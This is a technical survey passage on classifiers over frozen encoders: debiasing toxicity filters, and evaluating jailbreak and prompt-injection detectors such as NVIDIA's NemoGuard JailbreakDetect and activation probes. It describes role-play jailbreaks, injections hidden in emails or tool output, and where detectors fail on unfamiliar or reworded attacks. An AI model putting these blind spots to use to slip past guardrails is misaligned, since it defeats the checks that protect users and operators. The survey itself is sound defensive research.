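If the encoder represents hostility and group mentions separately, training a new head on better-balanced examples should reduce the bias. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Civil Comments. They fine-tuned the text encoder BERT together with a head in the usual way. They then discarded the head, froze the encoder and trained a logistic regression as the new head on held-out comments, sampled so that each combination of group and toxicity label was about equally common. They trained the new head ten times on different samples and averaged the weights.

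Worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, while mean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of 16 overlapping groups (toxic and harmless comments for each of eight identities). Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, reached 69.9% worst-group accuracy and needed identity labels for all the training data.

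Training a new head on the unchanged encoder raised worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points, so much of the problem must have been in the old head's weights. But the gain doesn't necessarily mean that fewer harmless comments were flagged. Mean accuracy fell by 4.9 points, and only about 11% of the training comments were toxic. If the new head had flagged no more harmless comments than the old one, its recall would have had to fall by more than 40 points to cause that drop. It almost certainly flags more harmless comments overall and catches more abuse. A builder who wants to stop wrongly flagging comments about gay people should check the false positive rate for those comments, because it can get worse even when worst-group accuracy improves.

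Kirichenko and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder on toxicity before freezing it, which most builders of small filters don't do. For images, they tried an encoder not trained on the task as well. With a balanced head, that encoder's worst-group accuracy was 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on a test of hair colour in celebrity photographs. Fine-tuning the encoder first raised these figures to 92.9% and 88.3%. So a new head on a general-purpose encoder can help a great deal, but how close it comes to the best result depends on the task.

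In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked why retraining the head helps even when the held-out data seem as unbalanced as the original data. They tested four datasets, including Civil Comments with all identities merged into one. Retraining gave a large improvement when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, and none when the balance was the same. Their measurements didn't support the explanation they had expected, which was based on how embeddings of the training examples cluster together late in training. Two methods that seemed to work without identity labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly. Retraining the head on more of the same data is therefore unlikely to help much.

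### Erasing the mention from the embedding

A builder can also try to remove the information about groups before the head sees the embedding. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier with weights v to predict the attribute, such as whether a comment mentions a group, and then removes the direction that the classifier used:

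z′ = z − [(v · z) / ‖v‖²] v

After the projection, v · z′ = 0, so that classifier can no longer predict the attribute. A new linear classifier can often still predict it using a different direction, so INLP repeats the training and projection until linear classifiers do no better than guessing.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' average embeddings, protects about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP. *LEACE* (2023) proves why the averages matter: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same mean embedding. The method of the same name makes the smallest edit that achieves this. For an attribute with two values, its formula reduces to

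z′ = z − [d · Σ⁻¹(z − μ) / (d · Σ⁻¹d)] d

where μ is the average embedding, d the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The formula moves the two averages to the same point. Any linear score then has the same average in both groups, because the average of a linear score is the score of the average embedding.

This guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the data used to fit the formula. Ravfogel and colleagues started with word embeddings from which a linear classifier could predict with 100% accuracy whether a word leaned male or female. After INLP, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. A filter with such a network as its head could keep using the attribute.

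Equal average scores are also the wrong goal when groups really differ in how often their comments are toxic. Return to the example with 30% and 10%, and suppose toxic comments score D points above harmless ones on average, whether or not they mention the group. If m₁ is the average score of harmless comments that mention the group and m₀ that of the other harmless comments, erasure requires

m₁ + 0.3D = m₀ + 0.1D

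so m₁ = m₀ − 0.2D. With D = 4, comments that mention the group end up 0.8 points lower than comparable comments that don't. The filter would wrongly flag fewer harmless comments about the group but miss more of the abuse against it.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) derive this shift in general form in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* and observe it in chest X-rays. They wanted to detect collapsed lungs without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment. After LEACE, the AUC of a linear head for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones.

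LEACE didn't fully hide the tubes either. Someone who knew the diagnosis could still distinguish patients with a tube from those without one, with an AUC of 0.771. He and colleagues call this "conditional leakage", and illustrate it with a number that is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. If the features are independent and each is present half the time, knowing only the number doesn't help predict either feature, but anyone who knows the number and one feature can work out the other. The four-input test would give I = −2 for this number, so it is also an extreme interaction.

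In the X-ray study, an alternative to LEACE equalised the averages separately among patients with and without the disease. It left about as much conditional leakage as LEACE but kept the linear head's AUC at 0.865. For a toxicity filter, the equivalent would be to equalise average scores separately among harmless and toxic comments. This comes closer to what the subgroup metrics measure, although nobody has shown that the X-ray result carries over to text.

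An experiment with short biographies, also in *LEACE*, gives another reason to check the head after erasure. A head on frozen BERT embeddings predicted people's professions, and its recall for men and women differed by 0.198 on a typical profession. Erasing gender reduced the gap to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the team retrained the head on the erased embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap grew to 0.158. The erasure had equalised the average embeddings for men and women overall, but the averages could still differ within a profession. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) found that traditional ways of debiasing word embeddings could increase a classifier's bias.

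### What current text encoders represent

These methods work best if encoders represent group mentions along straight directions. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer tested this in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (ESANN, April 2026), using eight datasets and 11 families of models, including BERT, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI's embedding models. They froze each model and trained a linear head and a small neural network to recognise identity groups. Overall, the linear heads did slightly better, but the difference was too small to matter in practice.

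Civil Comments was one of two exceptions, and the neural network did modestly better on it. This may be due more to the amount of data than to how encoders represent groups, because Civil Comments had 10 to 20 times as many training examples as the other hate-speech datasets. The network trained on Civil Comments also kept its advantage when the team tested it on other datasets, so it had not merely memorised one set of labels.

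With OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models, the family that LionGuard 2 uses, the linear head was at least as good even on Civil Comments. It also detected group mentions there more reliably than with any other family, with an average area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) of 0.60, compared with 0.46 for BERT and Llama. Groups are easier to correct for when an encoder represents them more clearly, but a toxicity head can also learn their base rates of toxicity more easily.

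The same OpenAI models did no better than chance at recognising African-American English in tweets. A classifier head has to detect the dialect to adjust for it. However, the result is uncertain because training failed for many of the other models on that dataset.

Schröder and colleagues recommend linear methods as the first choice, especially with the embeddings of large language models. That is sensible for detecting mentions of identity groups, but a neural network may still detect those mentions after linear erasure, as it did with the word embeddings.

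## NVIDIA's jailbreak detector, a random forest on text embeddings

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a language model to ignore its safety training, for example by telling it to play a character who has no rules. NVIDIA's NemoGuard JailbreakDetect tries to recognise such prompts before the model reads them. Like a toxicity classifier, it scores one text at a time, but it looks for attempts to manipulate a model.

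### From prompt to verdict

The detector uses a frozen encoder, arctic-embed-m-long, which the data company Snowflake built for text search. The encoder converts up to 8,192 tokens into 768 numbers, which a random forest then classifies. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the service returns a true-or-false verdict and a score between −1 and 1 that reflects both the verdict and the model's confidence. In an example from NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect* (2025), the message "hello this is a test" gets "false" and a score of −0.99.

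The random forest that developers can download from NVIDIA's *NemoGuard-JailbreakDetect* is a 4.69-megabyte file. The complete service uses 527 megabytes of disk space, according to NVIDIA's *Support Matrix*, and can run without a GPU.

In a tutorial, NVIDIA installs the detector as an "input rail" in NeMo Guardrails, its open-source library for putting checks around a language model. The library sends the user's message to the detector first. If the detector returns "true", the user gets a stock refusal and the main model, here a 70-billion-parameter Llama, never runs.

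The detector scores only the text it receives. That text doesn't include the main model's answer, so the detector can't catch an innocent-looking question that leads to a harmful reply. The tutorial's set-up doesn't check the output either. The input also leaves out earlier messages, the developer's instructions and any documents the model retrieves, unless the developer adds them.

The tutorial tries the detector on two prompts. The detector blocks a shortened version of a well-known role-play jailbreak and passes a question about the capital of France. The blocked prompt describes a character who ignores the rules, but it contains no harmful request. NVIDIA designed the detector to block such prompts, so a flag is weak evidence that the user wanted something dangerous.

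### How NVIDIA trained and tested it

*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) describes the research behind the detector. Galinkin and Sablotny combined three datasets and removed duplicates, which left 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 other prompts. Most of the prompts came from a collection that Shen and colleagues had gathered from places such as Reddit and Discord. Galinkin and Sablotny used 80% of the prompts for training and held back 20% for testing.

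They tried four encoders and four kinds of head: random forests, neural networks, XGBoost (which builds its trees one after another, each correcting the ones before) and a search for the most similar stored prompts. These are the results of the six best combinations on the held-out prompts:

| Encoder | Head | F1 | False positive rate | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | Random forest | 83.3 | 0.9% | 21.9% |
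| Meta | Random forest | 82.9 | 0.9% | 23.1% |
| NVIDIA E5 | Random forest | 82.4 | 0.9% | 23.8% |
| NV-Embed | Neural network | 82.4 | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| NV-Embed | Most similar prompt | 79.3 | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| NV-Embed | Ten most similar prompts | 75.4 | 4.1% | 12.6% |

The similarity search performed nearly as well as the forests without training a head, so much of the task, at least on this data, may be recognising prompts that resemble known jailbreaks. Galinkin and Sablotny didn't try a linear head, which would have shown whether the forest's extra complexity was worthwhile.

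They then compared the Snowflake forest with public detectors on two more datasets. The strongest competitor was PromptGuard, a detector from Meta that doesn't use a frozen encoder.

| Test set | Forest's F1 | False positive rate | Jailbreaks missed | PromptGuard's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | 83.3 | 0.9% | 21.9% | 45.2 |
| ToxicChat | 28.3 | 0.2% | 81.3% | 52.9 |
| JailbreakHub | 96.0 | 0.4% | 4.4% | 30.3 |

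Galinkin and Sablotny call JailbreakHub the most realistic of the three, but it also comes from Shen and colleagues' collection, so the forest had probably trained on most of it. If the forest recognised every jailbreak it had trained on and missed 21.9% of the remaining fifth, it would miss 0.2 × 21.9% = 4.4% overall, which is the rate in the table. The NVIDIA E5 forest doesn't fit this pattern, because its false positive rate rose to 14.3% on JailbreakHub. Galinkin and Sablotny don't explain why.

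ToxicChat, a set of messages that real users sent to a public chatbot, is a better test of how the forest handles unfamiliar prompts. The forest missed four out of five of the jailbreaks there, while PromptGuard missed 18.7% and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the other messages. Galinkin and Sablotny thought that ToxicChat's labels slightly overcount jailbreaks, but a slight overcount can't explain a gap that large.

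### What the model card leaves out

NVIDIA's current model card for *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* covers version 1.0 and gives only the JailbreakHub results. NVIDIA calls the model "industry leading" in the card and the "best-known, publicly-available model" for the task elsewhere. Its own researchers had found PromptGuard clearly better on ToxicChat.

Under technical limitations, NVIDIA reports false positives and false negatives on "less than 1% of evaluated examples". This is consistent with the detector missing 4.4% of jailbreaks, because the reported figure is a share of all prompts. If 9% of prompts are jailbreaks, as in the training data, missing 4.4% of them produces errors on only 0.4% of all prompts. A developer needs the 4.4% figure or, preferably, the 81.3% from ToxicChat.

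The card also lists different training data from the paper. Both include a set of 1,306 prompts from Hugging Face, but the card lists AdvBench and WildJailbreak in place of Shen and colleagues' collection. Its three sets add up to 8,213 prompts, about half the paper's total. Yet its results match the paper's to the last digit, so the two presumably describe the same forest, in which case at least one of the lists is wrong or incomplete.

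NVIDIA validated the detector only on English prompts. Where the card asks what measures it took against unwanted bias, the answer is "None".

The newer container, 1.10.1, supports more graphics chips. Its catalogue page is marked "End of Support", and according to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, the company retired its NeMo microservices on 1 October 2026. *Jailbreak Protection*, NVIDIA's documentation for the open-source library, lists the random forest as the only detector of its kind.

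The library's other two detectors use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. One of them catches 31% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7.4% of other prompts. The other catches 49 of 50 attacks that begin or end with machine-generated gibberish. That result was guaranteed because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks.

### Why a forest is awkward to audit

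The best forests in the paper had 100 trees, each applying up to 20 tests to a prompt, with each test checking a single embedding coordinate. If the released forest has the same settings, one classification can depend on up to 2,000 tests.

Random forest software can rank the embedding coordinates by importance, which measures how much the splits on each one helped separate the classes in training. The ranking is less informative here than for a forest that predicts loan defaults from income and age, because the top entry might be "coordinate 412", a label that doesn't correspond to a named concept.

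The encoder's training fixes only the angles and distances between embeddings. Suppose someone rotates the whole embedding space, so that each embedding z becomes Rz. Then

(Rz) · (Rz′) = z · z′

and every cosine similarity stays the same. The encoder is exactly as good as before, although all its coordinates have changed. A linear head can adapt by rotating its weights too, since (Rw) · (Rz) = w · z. A forest can't, because a question about one old coordinate becomes a question about a mixture of all 768 new ones. Retraining it would produce different splits and a different importance ranking, even though the embeddings contain the same information.

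Editing the embedding directly is also less informative for a forest than for a linear head. With a linear head, adding the same vector to any prompt's embedding changes the score by the same amount. A forest's score changes only when the edit crosses a split, so the effect depends on the prompt's original embedding.

### What an auditor can do instead

An auditor can test the detector with matched prompts without inspecting the forest's trees. For a jailbreak detector, the four-version test from the toxicity section would combine two kinds of framing (role-play or plain) with two kinds of request (harmful or harmless). If role-play raises the score and the request hardly matters, the detector responds to framing. The auditor should use many sets of prompts and compare how often each version is flagged. Log-odds suit a linear head but not a forest, because they become infinite when all the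 trees agree. The test can reveal only the effects of features the auditor chose to vary, and a change that has no effect on one prompt may still affect another that lies closer to a split.

A second option is a linear surrogate, a logistic regression trained to predict the forest's classifications from the same embeddings. It yields a single direction in the embedding space, which the auditor can compare with the directions for role-play, threats or length. The surrogate is useful only if it agrees with the forest, and the auditor should check this among the flagged prompts and among those near the threshold. Overall agreement is misleading because the forest flagged only about 8% of NVIDIA's held-out prompts, so a surrogate that never flagged anything would agree with it about 92% of the time. Even a close surrogate misses combinations of features that the forest can detect, because it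 is linear.

The auditor can also look up the training examples behind a verdict. A tree's estimate is the share of jailbreaks among the training prompts that ended up in the same leaf (the end point of a path through the tree) as the new prompt. Leaving aside any extra weight for the rarer class, the forest's probability is therefore a weighted vote of training prompts:

p(z) = Σᵢ aᵢ(z) yᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if training prompt i is a jailbreak and 0 if not. The weight aᵢ(z) of prompt i is an average over all trees. A tree contributes 1/n to the average if prompt i shares a leaf with the new prompt, where n is the number of training prompts in that leaf, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two trees. The first puts the new prompt in a leaf with four training prompts, three of them jailbreaks, and the second puts it in a leaf with two, both jailbreaks. Then p = (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875, and a jailbreak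 in both leaves contributes (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 0.375 to that total.

Sorting by these weights reflects the forest's decision more faithfully than sorting by cosine similarity, because the forest may not use most of what makes two embeddings similar. But the list doesn't show which shared feature caused the flag. If a novelist's harmless request gets flagged and its top ten matches are all long role-play jailbreaks, the cause could be the length, the role-play or the second-person instructions, and the auditor has to go back to testing matched prompts. The method also requires the training data, and NVIDIA has published two different lists of what that data includes.

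### Independent measurements

*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used NVIDIA's detector as a baseline for its own defence. The detector flagged 96.4% of the 1,405 jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection and 85.6% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench. The first set was in the paper's training data and the second is on the model card's list, so neither result is much evidence of how well the detector catches new attacks. Both sets contain only attacks, so they don't measure false alarms.

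Abouzaid and colleagues' table shows that the detector flagged 21.3% of prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the model processes. They describe its recall as high in their discussion, which contradicts the table. NVIDIA trained the detector on jailbreaks rather than injections. Abouzaid and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that attackers can still get past current guard systems.

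Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a broader comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, although Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent. It includes several of NVIDIA's newer guards, which are language models, but not JailbreakDetect, so it provides no evidence for NVIDIA's claims about the random forest.

Galinkin and Sablotny found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was poor at detecting jailbreaks and concluded that general-purpose models were still not very effective at it. That conclusion is out of date. In *BELLS-O* (2026), Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia tested 33 guard systems, including general models such as GPT-5.4. On three of four jailbreak datasets, the general models had a higher median detection rate than the specialised guards, and their median false positive rate was lower. However, they were slower, and the closed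 frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much.

### Reflex-Guard and the case for a cheap first filter

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, built a similar system with a smaller encoder, BGE-small, which has 33 million parameters and produces 384 numbers. They trained seven heads on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts and measured their speed on a modest data-centre graphics chip. The encoder alone took 35 milliseconds per prompt. These are four of the heads, two of which (HistGradientBoosting and LightGBM) build trees in sequence as XGBoost does:

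| Head | F1 | Recall | Encoder plus head | Whole pipeline, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistGradientBoosting | 95.5 | 95.9% | 45 ms | 70 ms |
| LightGBM | 95.4 | 95.8% | 38 ms | 55 ms |
| Logistic regression | 94.2 | 94.7% | 38 ms | 53 ms |
| Random forest | 94.1 | 95.2% | 167 ms | 194 ms |

The random forest was the slowest of the seven heads and no more accurate than logistic regression, which is much easier to audit. That forest had 500 trees, so NVIDIA's forest is probably faster, but Galinkin and Sablotny didn't measure latency. The results also may not carry over to Snowflake's embeddings, but they give NVIDIA a good reason to test a linear head.

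The paper's two headline figures come from different classifiers. The 95.9% recall is HistGradientBoosting's. The 37.6 milliseconds is LightGBM's, and it excludes the overhead of the full pipeline, although the paper calls it "end-to-end". With logistic regression, one request in a hundred took longer than 326 milliseconds, well over the team's target of 100. The team compares its system with Llama Guard 2, a guard based on a language model, at 255 milliseconds, but took that figure from earlier work and didn't run the other guards on its own hardware.

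To combine accuracy and speed, Ahmed and colleagues divide recall by the logarithm of the latency:

score = 100 × recall / log₂(latency + 1)

Logistic regression scores 16.8 and Llama Guard 2 scores 11.9. Because the formula ignores false positives, a rule that blocked every prompt within one millisecond would score 100.

Ahmed and colleagues report a false positive rate of 5.4% for logistic regression, about six times that of NVIDIA's forest on its own held-out prompts. HistGradientBoosting caught all the test prompts from two families of attack and none from a third. Ahmed and colleagues propose a much lower threshold for suspected attacks of the third kind, and report that it caught them all without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts. But the same classifier's precision at the normal threshold was 95.2%, so it must have flagged some harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold can only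 add flags, so one of the results is wrong unless the two tests used different harmless prompts.

Ahmed and colleagues recommend using their system as one layer among several, with uncertain cases going to a person or a slower model. If the slower model takes 50 times as much compute as the detector, and the detector sends it 10% of prompts, the average compute per prompt is 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6 units, where one unit is a single run of the detector. Running the slower model on every prompt would take 50 units each.

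NVIDIA's forest at its default threshold is poorly suited to selecting prompts for a slower check. Suppose that 1,000 of a million prompts are jailbreaks. At the error rates from the held-out test, the forest would send about 10,000 prompts to the slower model, including 781 of the jailbreaks, and the other 219 would go unchecked. At the miss rate from ToxicChat, 813 would go unchecked. Blocking the flagged prompts outright and sending everything else to the slower model would get the missed jailbreaks checked, but would reduce the slower model's work by only about 1%. A developer who wants to miss fewer jailbreaks and still greatly reduce that work would have to lower the forest's threshold and measure its recall again on their own traffic, because NVIDIA publishes error rates for only one setting.

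## Prompt classifiers that learn the dataset instead of the harm

NVIDIA's forest did much worse on ToxicChat than on prompts from the collections it had trained on. Drops like this may happen because builders usually train on a combination of public datasets, many of which contain only harmful prompts or only harmless ones. AdvBench, for example, contains only harmful requests, while Dolly contains only ordinary instructions. Any feature that identifies AdvBench also predicts the label "harmful", so a classifier can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

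The usual test can't detect whether a classifier has learned the dataset instead of the harm. Builders shuffle all the prompts together before holding some back, so the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts, and a prompt's source predicts its label as well in the test as it did in training.

### An example with two datasets

Suppose a builder has two datasets of equal size, one of harmful one-line commands and one of harmless business emails. The encoder produces two numbers. The first, x₁, tracks format and averages 1 for commands and −1 for emails, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second, x₂, tracks harm and averages 1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1, because harm is harder to recognise than an email. If the variation is normal and independent, the best linear head weights each coordinate by the difference between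 the class averages divided by the variance:

w₁ = 2 / 0.5² = 8

w₂ = 2 / 1² = 2

The score s = 8x₁ + 2x₂ correctly classifies 98.7% of new prompts from the same two datasets. A head that used only x₂ would correctly classify 84.1%, so training gives more weight to the format.

Suppose someone hides a harmful instruction in an email. Such emails score 8(−1) + 2(1) = −6 on average, and the head flags only 9% of them. It also flags 91% of harmless one-line commands. Adding equal numbers of harmful emails and harmless commands to the training data would reduce w₁ to zero, but real embeddings contain many features like x₁, and a builder doesn't know them in advance.

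### Testing on datasets the classifier has never seen

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect in activation probes, which are heads that take a language model's internal states as input. The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or tool output. The harmless ones include Enron company emails and ordinary requests to chatbots.

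Merging two very similar datasets left 17. Six of these were entirely malicious, five were entirely harmless, and two of the six mixed ones were more than 90% malicious. Based on the dataset sizes, giving every prompt the more common label in its dataset would be right about 90% of the time. Ranking prompts by the share of malicious prompts in their dataset would give an AUC of about 0.97.

The main probe was a logistic regression on the 4,096 numbers in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, read at the end of the user's message. Fomin tested it in the ordinary way and then with leave-one-dataset-out testing:

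1. Remove one dataset completely from the training data.
2. Train a new head on the other 16.
3. Score the removed dataset with that head.
4. Put the dataset back and repeat with the next one, until each has been left out once.
5. Report the accuracy for each dataset, and pool all the scores to compute one AUC.

| Language model | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
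| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Part of this drop may come from pooling. Each dataset's scores come from a different head, and if one head generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when both rank their own prompts well. But the AUC was also low within some datasets. It was only 0.655 on BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables.

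Six datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Other prompts from it in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (injections, mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks, mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
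| SafeGuard (injections, mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (injections, mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences between them mean little. The Enron row is effectively a false positive rate. A probe trained on other Enron emails flagged 0.8% of the emails in this row, while a probe trained without any Enron emails flagged 17.4%.

Results for unfamiliar datasets were also hard to predict. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, although both contain direct harmful requests. On InjecAgent, which plants instructions in tool output, detection was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B, zero with Qwen-3.5-2B, and 64.8% with the last layer of Llama-3.3-70B, so a larger model didn't reliably help.

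Leaving out one dataset can still be too easy a test if a similar one stays in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, along with any other direct harmful requests, detection of such requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

High scores on familiar benchmarks are still common. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak for a probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin's probe had a left-out accuracy of 78.6% on a version of that dataset that was 91% malicious, so flagging every prompt would have scored higher, at 91%.

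The probes were still useful compared with other guards. At a false positive rate of 3.0%, the left-out probe caught 60.4% of hidden injections, compared with 27.4% for Meta's LlamaGuard. LlamaGuard did much better on direct harmful requests, catching 97.4% to the probe's 63.9%. The comparison may favour LlamaGuard, because its training data could have included some of these datasets.

### Why removing the source did not help

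If the probe relies on the source, an obvious remedy is to remove information about the source from the activations. Fomin trained a second logistic regression to name a prompt's dataset, which it did correctly 89.1% of the time. The 16 main directions in its weights form a subspace that predicts the dataset. The next step was to measure how much of the safety probe's weight vector w lies in that subspace:

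share = ‖Pw‖² / ‖w‖²

Here P projects a vector onto the 16 directions. The share was 9.2%, compared with 0.4% for random subspaces of the same size. (The paper calls this a share of the norm, but the 0.4% matches 16/4,096, which is the expected share of the squared norm.)

The signals for source and safety overlap, but this alone doesn't prove that the probe relies on the source. In the two-dataset example, the labels "harmful" and "from the first dataset" are identical, so training gives both classifiers the same weights. The overlap would be 100% even if the encoder represented only harm. Random subspaces are therefore a weak comparison, because a genuine harm detector would also overlap with the source classifier when most datasets have only one label. Fomin likewise describes the overlap as consistent with entanglement but not proof of it.

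Projecting out the 16 directions lowered left-out accuracy by 1.75 points on average, while removing random directions changed it by 0.02. The effect varied widely between datasets. Detection rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. A direction that separates AdvBench from Dolly contains information about harm as well as about the source, and projecting it out removes both. Linear erasure had the same problem with chest tubes and collapsed lungs.

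Fomin tried six other remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and training a network to hide the source. The best of the seven raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Fomin did not tune them exhaustively, so one of them might do better with more tuning.

### Shortcuts that depend on the mixture

To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, or feature, then gets its own weight in a new safety probe. Retention measures how well that weight survives when a dataset is left out:

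rⱼ = min over datasets i of (wⱼ without dataset i) / (wⱼ with all datasets)

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.5 when the most important dataset is missing, its retention is 0.25. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe, 14 had a retention of 0.5 or less, and Fomin classes these as shortcuts. Eight of the 14 were about as active on harmless prompts as on malicious ones and mainly identified a dataset, for instance by its email formatting.

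The other six features were at least 1.5 times as likely to be active on malicious prompts, so they looked like plausible signs of an attack. Fomin calls them "context-dependent shortcuts" because their link to harm depends on which datasets are in the mixture. For example, a role-play feature could get a large weight if one dataset supplied most of the malicious role-play and no other supplied harmless role-play. That weight would collapse if the dataset were removed. For one of the six, the weight fell to 3% of its original value when Jayavibhav was left out. Checking only how often the feature is active on malicious and harmless prompts would not have revealed this dependence.

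The share of shortcuts depends on the retention cutoff: it is 14% at 0.3, 28% at 0.5 and 56% at 0.7. A weight can also fall because a similar feature takes over its role, which would be harmless. Deleting all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUC on mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop on unfamiliar datasets, which is well established but still unexplained.

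### Harmless prompts with a harmful shape

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, took a more direct approach by changing the prompts themselves. They trained heads on the last layer of seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with one harmful dataset and one harmless one. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets, but between 0% and 30.5% on HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% on AdvBench. The heads classified 79% to 95% of Dolly's harmless prompts correctly, so they tended to call unfamiliar prompts harmless. This test is harsher than Fomin's because it used only two datasets for training, while Fomin's left 16.

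The team then replaced the language model with naive Bayes, a simple method that used only counts of words and short phrases. It scored 84% to 100% on the familiar datasets, mostly above 95%. These datasets are therefore too easy to show whether a probe recognizes harm. But the result doesn't prove that the probes use the same words, because two classifiers can get the same score in different ways.

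Testing on queries with misleading wording can separate classifiers that rely on wording from those that go beyond it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what capabilities a query calls for and tested them on 220 such queries. The probes were right 79% of the time, against about 62% for a word-count classifier and for a head on sentence embeddings. That task has nothing to do with harm, but it shows how the results can reveal a probe that goes beyond wording.

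For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o swap the harmful words in each prompt for harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these cleaned prompts is "harmless", but the heads gave it to only 8% to 37% of them and flagged the other 63% to 92%. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts so that they no longer had the typical form of the originals, and most of the false alarms disappeared. These are the results for AdvBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training set:

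| Model | Harmful originals flagged | Cleaned prompts flagged | Cleaned and paraphrased prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

For Llama, removing the harm lowered the flag rate by 20 points, and rephrasing the harmless version lowered it by another 75. The heads evidently responded mostly to the form of the instruction. The experiment lacks a fourth version, a paraphrased harmful prompt, which would show whether the heads still flag harm without the familiar phrasing. The cleaned prompts are also in slightly odd English, because the team asked for substitutes that sounded or looked like the original words.

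Alarming words also led to false positives. The heads flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include "How to kill a Python process".

Changing the head made little difference. Logistic regression and a small neural network also got only 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts right. The language models did far better when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, with accuracies of 96.5% to 100% on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. They give no results for the models on the cleaned prompts, though, so the comparison omits the hardest case. They do show that this kind of training does little to make a head learn about harm, since the phrasing already separates the two datasets.

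### The case for a more stable signal

Three papers from 2026 find more robust signals. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) studies attention heads, which move information between parts of a text inside a language model and are unrelated to classifier heads. It compares harmful requests that a model refused with jailbreak versions of the same requests that the model answered. Some attention heads responded much less to the jailbreak versions, but others, mostly in the middle layers, responded more strongly. The model could therefore still contain a warning signal while it was complying.

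The team built a detector that averages the strongest of these signals across many components. With Llama-3-8B, its average F1 over ten test sets was 0.888, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a dedicated guard model. WildGuard still did better on most of the sets. With Llama-2-7B, the detector's average F1 was 0.752. The team calls the method training-free, but it uses labelled prompts to choose the components and the threshold.

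It is less clear that the signal represents harm. In the attention heads that stayed active, the increase came mainly from the wording of the jailbreak. The wording contributed a median of about 1.5 standard deviations, and the harmful request contributed a median close to zero. A signal like this helps catch jailbreaks, but a harmless request in the same jailbreak wording might also trigger it. The detector flagged 58% of a set of harmless prompts that safety systems often refuse, which is within the range Wang and colleagues found on XSTest.

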